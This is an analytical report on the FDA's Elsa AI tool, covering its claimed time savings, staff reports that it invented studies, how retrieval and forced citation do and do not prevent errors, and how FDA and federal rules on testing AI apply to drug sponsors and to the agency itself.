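Some of the FDA's efficiency gains from AI may come from tools other than Elsa. Tiffany Branch, who directs an FDA management office, told the May conference that AI tools let the agency process public records requests 85% more efficiently. She could mean that staff handle 85% more requests in the same time, which would cut the time per request by about 46%, or that each request takes 85% less time, which would let staff handle more than six times as many. The FDA gets about 12,000 requests a year, and the number is growing by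 20% annually. At that rate, the extra requests would cancel out the gain in less than three and a half years under the first reading.

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review. In March, Makary spoke of cutting this to two minutes "once we get up and running with that new system". In May, Dahut wrote that AI was already reducing these 60-day reviews to hours. Even if that is true, 60 days is the deadline rather than the time the work takes, and the agency still has to assess the drug after it accepts the application.

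A convincing test would give similar tasks to reviewers with and without Elsa, and count the time they spend checking and correcting Elsa's answers. The FDA does not appear to have published such a test.

### More AI and fewer staff

The FDA introduced Elsa soon after losing many of its employees. Athni writes that HHS dismissed about 3,500 of them in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. Others took early retirement. By November 2026, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

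If the 17,000 hours are accurate, they equal a year's work for about eight full-time employees. Elsa may save more time than the FDA measured, or improve the work in other ways, but the published savings are far too small to make up for the lost staff.

Commissioner Makary hoped to pay for new scientists in another way, by merging computer systems and software licences. In April 2026, he said this would save at least $120 million a year, which the agency would spend partly on rehiring as many as 3,000 scientists. But if it rehired 3,000, even the full $120 million would be only $40,000 per scientist, which is unlikely to cover salary and benefits.

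The shortage also affects how safely the FDA can use Elsa, because the agency relies on its experts to check the tool's output. Athni warns that sudden job cuts could leave too few people to check it, and that reviewers who let AI summarise the evidence for years may become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

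## Why Elsa invents studies, and what catches the errors

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the FDA launched Elsa, CNN reported that the tool was making up studies. Sarah Owermohle's article, *FDA's artificial intelligence is supposed to revolutionize drug approvals. It's making up studies*, is still the best-known evidence that Elsa hallucinates, or presents false output as fact.

### What FDA employees reported

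Six current and former FDA officials spoke to CNN anonymously. They said Elsa could be useful for routine writing, such as meeting notes, summaries and email templates. But three current employees said it had also made up studies or misrepresented real ones, and CNN cited documents it had seen. "It hallucinates confidently," said one employee, who considered its output unreliable unless staff had time to double-check it. Another said watching for fake studies wasted a lot of time.

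Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that Elsa also gave staff wrong answers to basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class are approved for children, and produced an apology when they corrected it.

NOTUS reported a similar problem the following week. An FDA reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was believable enough that the reviewer's colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a legal provision they knew existed and got a broken link. Staff could report only the mistakes they noticed, so these accounts leave out any they missed.

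These accounts are good evidence that Elsa invented sources in mid-2025, but they don't show how often. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that it did so "frequently", but no published account counts right and wrong answers or links a false study to a decision about a drug. Two employees told CNN that Elsa could not yet help with reviews, although the FDA had said at the launch that Elsa was already speeding up some of them.

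### How officials replied

Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. Training was voluntary too, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Walsh acknowledged that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", like other large language models. (Gizmodo attributes this remark to Makary, but CNN and The Decoder attribute it to Walsh.)

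The FDA's spokesman, William Maloney, was less conciliatory. He wrote that CNN had taken information out of context and had led with "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. That doesn't answer the main accusation, which came from three current employees, although they may have used an earlier version. Gizmodo asked Maloney what CNN had got wrong and received no answer. Soon afterwards, a health department spokesperson accepted CNN's central point, telling NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

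Elsa carried disclaimers from the first week. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes one: "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses." Other disclaimers stated that Elsa was not a "decision maker" and that human experts had to make all regulatory decisions.

Walsh had been more confident in June. He told an industry meeting that when staff work on documents, Elsa "forces citations" and "can't hallucinate", according to RAPS. He later clarified that this applied only when staff used a document library and Elsa had to cite it. Without a library, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other model.

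The employees in CNN's report may have been asking questions without a library, so the report does not disprove this narrower claim. In July, Walsh told CNN that an update in the coming weeks would let users upload documents to their own libraries, so many staff may not have had the protection he described in June.

### How a language model makes up a study

A language model writes a citation the way it writes any other text, one small piece at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely various pieces are to come next and picks one of the more likely ones. Nothing in this process checks whether the study exists unless other software looks it up.

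Suppose a reviewer asks for studies of liver damage in children who took a little-known drug. The model has learned what references look like from the huge number in its training data. It starts with the surname of someone who publishes on liver damage, adds a recent year, and writes a title containing the drug's name and the word "paediatric". It then probably names a leading liver journal and adds a volume and page numbers. The result is a reference that is plausible in every part, to a paper that doesn't exist.

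The model is more reliable on famous papers because they are cited many times in its training text. An obscure study may be cited once or not at all, so the model guesses more of the details. However, a reviewer is more likely to need help finding the obscure study.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as brain injuries). The rate of invented references seemed to differ between topics, but ten topics are too few to establish a pattern. The same question can also produce different references each time, according to the paper, so if Elsa gives one reviewer a fake study, a colleague who repeats the question may not see it.

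Training can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. A model trained to score well on such tests will learn to guess. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising wrong answers, but the model still can't look up a paper on its own.

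Misrepresented research has a similar cause. A model may reproduce the title of a real study correctly and then give the result that studies of that kind usually have. This error is harder to notice than an invented study, because a search for the title will find a real study.

### What forced citation can prevent

When staff use a document library, the model writes its answer from passages in their files. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA AI policy official, told PharmaVoice that the FDA designed the system to confine the model to trusted databases for each FDA centre. Fakhouri said the aim was to reduce hallucinations, which is more realistic than Walsh's claim that the model "can't" hallucinate.

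The FDA has not published how it makes Elsa cite sources. In a simple version, software numbers the passages and the model must put a passage number after each statement. The software rejects any number that doesn't match a passage and adds the document's title and page itself, so the model can't cite a document that isn't in the library.

But this check only confirms that the cited passage exists, not that it supports the statement. Suppose a library contains the final report of a trial in which 4 of 60 patients on a high dose had raised liver enzymes, and a reviewer asks how many patients on that dose had liver problems. The search might pick an interim report that lists only two cases, and the model would give the wrong number but cite a real passage. Or the search might find the final report, but the model might misread the table and answer "4 of 120". Both citations would pass the check.

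The worst mistake might be an omission. If an appendix describes a patient who developed jaundice and died, but the search does not select that page, Elsa's answer could match every passage it cites and still leave out the most important case. Checking every citation would not reveal the omission.

The model could invent a study even when it cites a genuine document. A company's report may identify earlier research only by author and year. If a reviewer asks for the full reference, the model could make up the title and journal while correctly citing the page that mentions the research.

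One reviewer's account describes how Elsa performed with documents in its first week. The reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared the reports with international standards. The reviewer checked the responses and found only two minor mistakes, which is encouraging, but did not say how many responses they checked.

For complex tasks, retrieval might lower the overall rate of hallucinations but make the remaining ones "harder to spot", according to Rodman, an outside expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. An answer with a real title and page number looks as if someone has already checked it.

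### How often citations support the answer

No published test measures how often Elsa's citations support its answers, so the best available evidence comes from tests of other systems. In those tests, invented sources are much rarer than real sources that don't fully support the statements citing them.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. Two of the three models cited real sources nearly every time. The third, GLM-5.1, fabricated more citations, mostly clinical trial registration numbers, which would be an especially problematic error at the FDA.

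The researchers then checked whether the 4,649 real citations supported the claims attached to them. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Wrong papers were about as common in otherwise well-supported answers as in other answers, so a reviewer can't assume that a good answer has good citations. AI models judged the citations, and a second model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

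*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), in which human experts judged AI answers on a similar scale, counted a passage as partial support for a statement if it was relevant but the reader also needed outside knowledge or extra assumptions. An expert reviewer might accept some of these citations. In other cases, the missing assumption might be what the FDA has to decide, such as whether a result in adults also applies to children.

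*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, on medical topics. An automated checker compared 12,175 statements with the web pages they cited and found that the pages supported 47.1% of them. The checker was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval: 45.3% to 68.6%). Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Forcing a model to cite would fix the missing citations, but not the ones that fail to support a statement.

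A test with a small library produced a much better result. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that every claim in its system's answers had support from at least one retrieved passage. This system was closer to what Walsh described, because it worked from a selected collection of documents. But the test used few questions and an AI judge. It also counted a claim as supported even if the answer did not cite the right passage, and the paper warns that the 100% score does not measure citation accuracy.

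Elsa's accuracy with a good library is probably somewhere between these results. Unsolved research questions are harder than finding a number in a company's report, and the open web contains more unreliable material than an FDA file. But a drug application can be far larger and messier than the collection in a small experiment. Averaging the published rates would be a mistake, because researchers use different questions, scoring rules and definitions of support. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found this problem throughout research on these systems in health care.

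Walsh's claim is therefore plausible if "hallucinate" means citing a document that does not exist, but almost certainly too strong if it also covers saying something that a cited document does not support.

A correct answer can also lack support. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* that many tests compare a model's answers with human judgments without checking whether the source contains the evidence. The FDA needs that evidence even when the answer is right, because a company can challenge a decision and the agency must be able to justify it.

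### An illustrative example: 20 citations

Even a low error rate matters in a long document. Suppose each citation has a 5% chance of being false, and the errors are independent. The chance that a summary with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The 5% is invented and is not an estimate for Elsa. The table gives the chance of at least one false citation for other error rates and lengths.

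| Chance that each citation is false | 5 citations | 20 citations | 50 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

To keep the chance below 5% in a 20-citation summary, no more than about one citation in 390 could be false.

In practice, the errors would probably not be independent. If models invent more references on obscure topics, the false ones will cluster in fewer summaries. At a 5% error rate, a 20-citation summary contains one false citation on average. If all the false citations were in a quarter of the summaries, those would average four each and the rest would have none. Staff who mostly use Elsa for familiar topics could find it reliable, while a colleague who works on rare diseases finds it useless.

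### How long checking takes

The FDA relies on people to catch these mistakes. When it announced Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, the FDA said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation." If they verify everything, they will catch many errors, but Elsa will save them less time.

A reviewer can quickly check that a study exists by searching for its title, and software could do this automatically. Checking that the study supports the summary takes much longer. If the first check takes one minute per citation and the second takes 15, then 20 citations would take 20 minutes for the first check and five hours for the second. A reviewer who would have needed two days to find and summarise the studies still saves a lot of time, but the saving is much smaller than the drop from days to six minutes that Makary quoted at the launch.

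A reviewer in a hurry might check only some of the citations. If one citation out of 20 is false, checking five at random will find it a quarter of the time. It makes more sense to start with the statements that could change a decision, such as the number of deaths, and spend less time on background.

Evidence that a summary leaves out takes the most work to check for. Gizmodo gives the example of a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper on a new drug. The only sure way to find out whether the summary omits a warning sign is to read the paper, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

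People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Gizmodo mentions a study in which programmers took 20% longer on tasks with AI, though they were convinced it made them more efficient. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and reviewing drugs is different work, but the result is a reason to measure the time instead of relying on what staff remember.

Software could do some of the checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that breaks a medical answer into separate facts and checks each one. But automated checkers also make mistakes. The one in *Does the Citation Matter?* was too strict, so a reviewer using it would have had to recheck many statements that were fine. A checker that was too lenient would be more dangerous, because nobody would recheck the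 errors it missed.

### Whether several layers of review are enough

Walsh also told the June 2025 meeting that FDA work goes through "multiple layers of individuals" before release, and that there was "not really a chance" of anything going out without many people reviewing it. He said the staff were brilliant and would notice when something was wrong.

Several layers of review can be very effective if each person checks independently. In the 20-citation example, suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the false citations. One reviewer cuts the chance that the summary still contains a false citation from 64% to about 10%. A second who checks everything again cuts it to about 1%. But if everyone who signs after the first reviewer assumes the sources have already been checked, the chance stays at about 10%.

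People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may accept a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Experiments have found both mistakes among trained professionals, including pilots and doctors. The FDA has not published a test of its own reviewers, so it is unclear how much this affects them. Their scepticism in 2025 probably helped, since people who expect fake studies look for them. If Elsa is now right more often, its users may check less, and a rare mistake could be more likely to get through.

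Expert knowledge catches only some of these errors. A specialist may recognise that Elsa has misreported the result of a well-known trial, but no one can remember every small study. The reviewer's colleagues worked at the agency that would have written the invented guidance, yet they found the mistake only by searching for the document.

In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report that cited at least seven studies that did not exist, according to an analysis by NOTUS. Nobody involved had caught the false references before publication. AI may have generated them, but there is no evidence that the commission used Elsa. The report was also not an FDA decision about a drug, which normally gets a much closer review.

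### What is known about the current Elsa

The 2025 reports are a poor guide to Elsa 4.0 because the FDA has since changed the main model and added functions. Researchers also have to repeat their tests when models change. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, for example, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on 70 orthopaedic recommendations because earlier models had frequently made up references or cited the wrong ones.

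Elsa may well invent fewer studies today, but it can also make new kinds of mistakes. For example, every figure in one of its charts could come from the right document, and the chart could still mislead by comparing the number of side effects in two groups without adjusting for one group having twice as many patients.

The FDA gave no accuracy figures when it announced Elsa 4.0. Hogan Lovells wrote that month that it was still unclear to what extent Elsa might invent citations or misrepresent findings. In July, Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the agency was still not transparent enough about how it uses AI. If companies knew how Elsa processed their applications, they could label their data to help both Elsa and the reviewer find the relevant information.

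There appears to be no public independent audit of Elsa's accuracy and no public congressional inquiry into its false citations. There is no documented case of an Elsa error affecting an FDA decision, but that is weak evidence that none has, because much of the agency's review work is confidential and final documents don't have to identify which parts began as AI output.

The FDA could measure Elsa's accuracy without waiting for a mistake to become public. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* describes a suitable design. The researchers wrote 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer and put each one to six AI systems three times. In a further experiment, they tested the same models with and without access to the guideline, using an automated judge that was not told which answers came from which condition. The FDA could run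 a similar test on old drug applications whose important findings its reviewers already know, and count Elsa's invented sources, unsupported statements and omitted findings.

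## Which rules apply to the sponsors' AI and to the FDA's own

The FDA has published detailed advice on how drug companies should test AI before using its output as evidence. The advice doesn't cover Elsa, which falls under the general rules for AI in federal agencies. Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has called AI "super intelligence" in all official correspondence and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The documents below use the older term.

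### What the FDA asks of companies

The main document is FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It applies when an AI model produces information meant to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and it also excludes work such as drafting an application if the AI doesn't affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study.

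The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and whether other evidence will also count towards the answer.
3. Assess the risk that the model will lead to a harmful wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for this particular use.
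5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

In the third step, which determines how much work the later ones require, the FDA combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be.

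In the first of the agency's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so patients in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home instead. The model's influence is high because nothing else goes into the decision. The consequence of an error is also high, because a patient wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

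A model checks images of Drug B's vials for the right volume. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The consequence rating depends on the question, not on how the company uses the model. Human checks can therefore reduce the model's influence, but they can't make a dangerous mistake less serious.

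### An example: serious side effects in a live feed

Suppose a company wants a language model to read doctors' notes in an early cancer trial and signal the FDA whenever a patient has a serious side effect. The draft guidance would cover this use, since a missed event could affect patients' safety. The question might be whether any patient has had a reaction that suggests the dose is too high. A wrong answer could expose the next patients to a dangerous dose, so the consequence is high. The model's influence depends on who else is looking for side effects.

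The ratings below apply the FDA's method to this invented case. The agency has not published a rating for the software in either trial.

| Arrangement | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sends signals on its own | High | High | High |
| A nurse confirms each event before the signal goes out | Low for reported events, high for missed ones | High | Medium when the FDA acts on a signal, high when it relies on there being none |
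| Staff also look for events without the model | Low | High | Medium |

A nurse who checks the events the model flags can remove false alarms but won't find events the model missed, such as the two in the earlier example of 1,000 notes. The nurse's judgement therefore supports the FDA's decision if it pauses a trial because of a confirmed event, but the FDA is relying on the model alone if it allows a higher dose because it has received no signals.

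The check on Drug B's vials avoids this weakness because the manufacturer chooses its sample regardless of the model's results. The nurse could similarly read a random tenth of the 953 unflagged notes, but those 95 or so notes would include at least one of the two missed events only about 19% of the time. Random checks are therefore a poor way to protect the patients in a single trial, though they work well for estimating how often a model fails across many trials.

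In the AstraZeneca and Amgen trials, the FDA still gets the usual safety reports and will later get the full data, so any model in the real-time feed has less influence on the agency's decisions than it would if the feed were the only evidence. If the agency began deciding from the feed's signals alone, the same software would become riskier.

### Testing the model

The FDA would ask for little information about some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may want everything on its list, including the model's design, training data and performance on data not used to develop it. A company could get this test data from a different trial or health system.

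The agency also wants confidence intervals for every performance estimate. A model that finds 18 of 20 serious events has a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. Serious events are uncommon, so a company might need notes from several trials to collect 200 of them.

If a nurse confirms the events, the FDA wants the company to test the nurse and the model together. Only 38% of the flags in the example were correct, and a nurse used to false alarms may start to reject real events too. The pair would then miss more events than the model does alone.

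A company that uses a pre-trained model should specify its training data and explain how it was developed. This can be difficult with language models, because a commercial AI developer may not share that information. According to Al-Faruque, PhRMA told the FDA that third-party tools can pose regulatory challenges and suggested using the wider pilot to look for ways to help sponsors choose the right tools.

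If the model tests poorly, the company can add other evidence or more safeguards, improve the model or its testing, try a different kind of model, or narrow the model's use. In this example, staff could read every note from the two weeks after each dose and leave only the later notes to the model.

The FDA usually assesses AI output that a company produced at one point in time and then locked, but a live feed runs for the whole trial. If the developer updates the model partway through, later signals come from a version that the company may never have tested. The FDA recommends monitoring a model's performance and repeating some tests after an important change, although it discusses this mainly for drug manufacturing.

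### Which standards are binding

The FDA marked the 2025 document "Not for Implementation", as it does with other drafts. The FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in June 2026, as did the government's guidance portal in late July, and no final version is easy to find. Even a final version would not be law. When the FDA uses "should" in guidance, it is recommending an approach, and a company may take another that meets the legal requirements.

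In July the drug centre added further guidance to its agenda for the year, on software assurance for AI systems used in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). It does not have to issue everything on the agenda.

The FDA nevertheless wrote in its April request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), that it "will apply considerations" from the draft in the wider pilot. It also based the pilot on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the FDA's summary, the framework's principles are that AI should be valid, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, privacy-protective and fair.

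Some of these principles go beyond the seven steps. For example, the draft guidance leaves cybersecurity and the protection of trial participants to other rules. For the side effect model, the company might have to show who is responsible if the model misses an event, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and whether a doctor can see which sentence led to a flag.

In *FDA's AI in Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies to expect questions about how they manage an AI tool as well as how accurate it is. The firm thought the pilot's measures could become a template for what the FDA expects elsewhere. It also warned that unclear or overly detailed demands could lead to expensive "box-checking" that does little to reduce risk. BIO, the biotech trade group, asked the FDA how much documentation would be enough to show alignment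 with the framework.

Two other standards are also voluntary in the United States. One is the international guideline on good clinical practice, which makes sponsors responsible for their contractors' work whether or not it involves AI. The other is a set of ten principles for good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026. The FDA describes the principles as something companies "can consider".

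The binding rules are older federal laws and regulations, mostly not about AI. They govern informed consent, ethics boards and experimental drugs, and they require the 7-day and 15-day safety reports. A company can decline to follow the seven steps, but it must meet these requirements whether or not it uses AI. It also has a practical reason to follow the FDA's advice, since the agency may not accept evidence from a model it doesn't trust.

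### What applies to the FDA's own tools

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The category covers AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about human health and safety, civil rights and several other matters, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025).

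An agency must test AI in this category before deployment, assess its likely impact and keep monitoring it. The law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* that an agency must stop using AI that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement. Agencies must publish their waivers and be ready to report on their safeguards to OMB, but reporting to OMB does not in itself make the test results public.

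Health agencies had until April 2026 to comply, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. A pilot can be exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. Elsa would be hard to call a small pilot, since most FDA staff use it, according to the agency.

The FDA has not announced whether it considers Elsa high-impact. The obvious place to record this is the AI inventory of HHS, the FDA's parent department. The inventory, kept under an earlier executive order, lists AI applications and their purposes, but not how often the AI is wrong. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study, which found that the AI uses the FDA reported there rose 148% between 2024 and 2025.

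The FDA could reasonably argue that Elsa's output is never the basis for a decision, because staff check the evidence and decide for themselves. But commissioner Makary told staff in his launch email that they could use Elsa to "expedite clinical protocol review", according to RAPS, and reviewing a protocol is part of deciding whether a trial is safe to start. Elsa also helps to identify inspection targets. Because the tool both summarises meetings and helps to review drugs, it would make more sense to classify each use separately than to give them all one label.

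The deadline for the safeguards had passed by the time Elsa 4.0 came out in May 2026, so the FDA should have tested the new version for any high-impact uses before releasing it. The agency has not published any such tests, but it may have done them, as the memo does not require publication.

Only parts of the FDA's policy on Elsa are public. Beyond the disclaimers and the promise of human verification, no public rules set out which checks a reviewer must make for each task. The drug centre has had an AI Council since 2024, which can oversee the centre's internal AI and helps it meet federal requirements, but staff throughout the FDA use Elsa.

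At a meeting on 20 April 2026 about the fees drug companies pay towards FDA reviews, participants from outside the agency asked whether it would publish its assessments of AI efficiency. The FDA's (2026) minutes record the question but no answer.

| | A company's AI | The FDA's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Draft guidance of 2025 | OMB memo of 2025 |
| Is it binding? | No | Yes, with waivers and an exemption for pilots |
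| What triggers the most testing | High influence and a serious consequence | A high-impact use |
| Who judges the tests | The company and the FDA | The agency, which may have to report to OMB |
| What the public sees | Depends on what the company or the FDA releases | An inventory and any waivers |

### Whether the FDA should meet its own standard

PhRMA argued in its comments on the wider pilot that the FDA should apply "symmetric expectations" to itself. If the agency used AI in the pilot, as officials had suggested it might, PhRMA wanted the FDA's tools to have a documented credibility assessment and change control, as appropriate. It also wanted a person to review the tools' output before it influenced a regulatory decision. PhRMA did not ask for these safeguards for everything Elsa does.

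Drug companies have an interest in extra requirements for the FDA's AI tools. A false alarm from one of these tools could delay a drug, and the company might not know that AI was involved. The requirements could also slow down a tool that finds real problems in companies' data. But patients also have an interest in accurate tools, because an FDA model that overlooks a danger could help a harmful drug reach them.

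The federal rules might also protect them least in the pilot. If the FDA used a new model to interpret signals from a few trials, it could try to claim the exemption for small pilots, and would then have to apply the safeguards only where practicable. PhRMA's proposal would fill that gap.

The FDA's own use of AI arguably warrants different treatment. Evidence that a company produces with AI may go straight into an application the company wants the agency to approve. FDA staff have no drug to sell, can look at the original documents, and make the decision themselves. Reviewers aren't expected to validate a search engine before looking up a paper, and an FDA employee who uses Elsa to tidy up meeting notes should not need a seven-step assessment either.

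The last point is right, but it doesn't require a different standard. The draft guidance already exempts comparable office work by companies and calls for little information about some low-risk models. Applying the same standard to the FDA would give it the same relief.

The argument that staff make the decision is weaker. Under the FDA's method, having a human make the decision can lower the model's influence rating, but the company still has to assess the risk. The FDA rates the risk of the model for Drug B as medium even though the manufacturer checks the vials independently. The agency also expects companies to test how well people and AI perform together. Such a test would be the best way to find out whether FDA reviewers catch Elsa's mistakes.

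How much the reviewer's judgement protects patients depends on the task. A reviewer who reads all the reports of deaths in a trial before asking Elsa to summarize them can correct the draft. A reviewer who asks Elsa which of 500 reports deserve attention may never open an important one. That reviewer still makes the decision, but from evidence the model selected, like the nurse who reads only the flagged notes.

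AI may also do some of the checking. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) lists both pre-market reviews and "review validation" among the tasks the FDA suggested for AI agents in December 2025. Validation could be as simple as looking for missing sections. But if one agent summarises the evidence and another checks the summary, the person who signs it may be relying on AI for both steps, and two agents built on the same model could make the same mistake.

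Change control is the easiest of PhRMA's requests to justify, because the FDA has already had to switch Elsa's main model from Claude to Gemini. If a company replaced its safety-signal model during a trial, it would have good reason to repeat its tests, and the FDA would probably ask for the results. FDA staff can check individual answers after a switch, but they can't tell from a few answers whether the new model misses more than the old one did.

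The FDA therefore has a good case for lighter testing of routine tasks, but not for exempting tools that select or summarise safety evidence. Even under equal standards, the FDA would be reviewing its own credibility report, whereas companies submit theirs to the agency. The FDA could publish a summary with the error rates for each important use, which would let outsiders judge the tools without seeing any company's confidential data.
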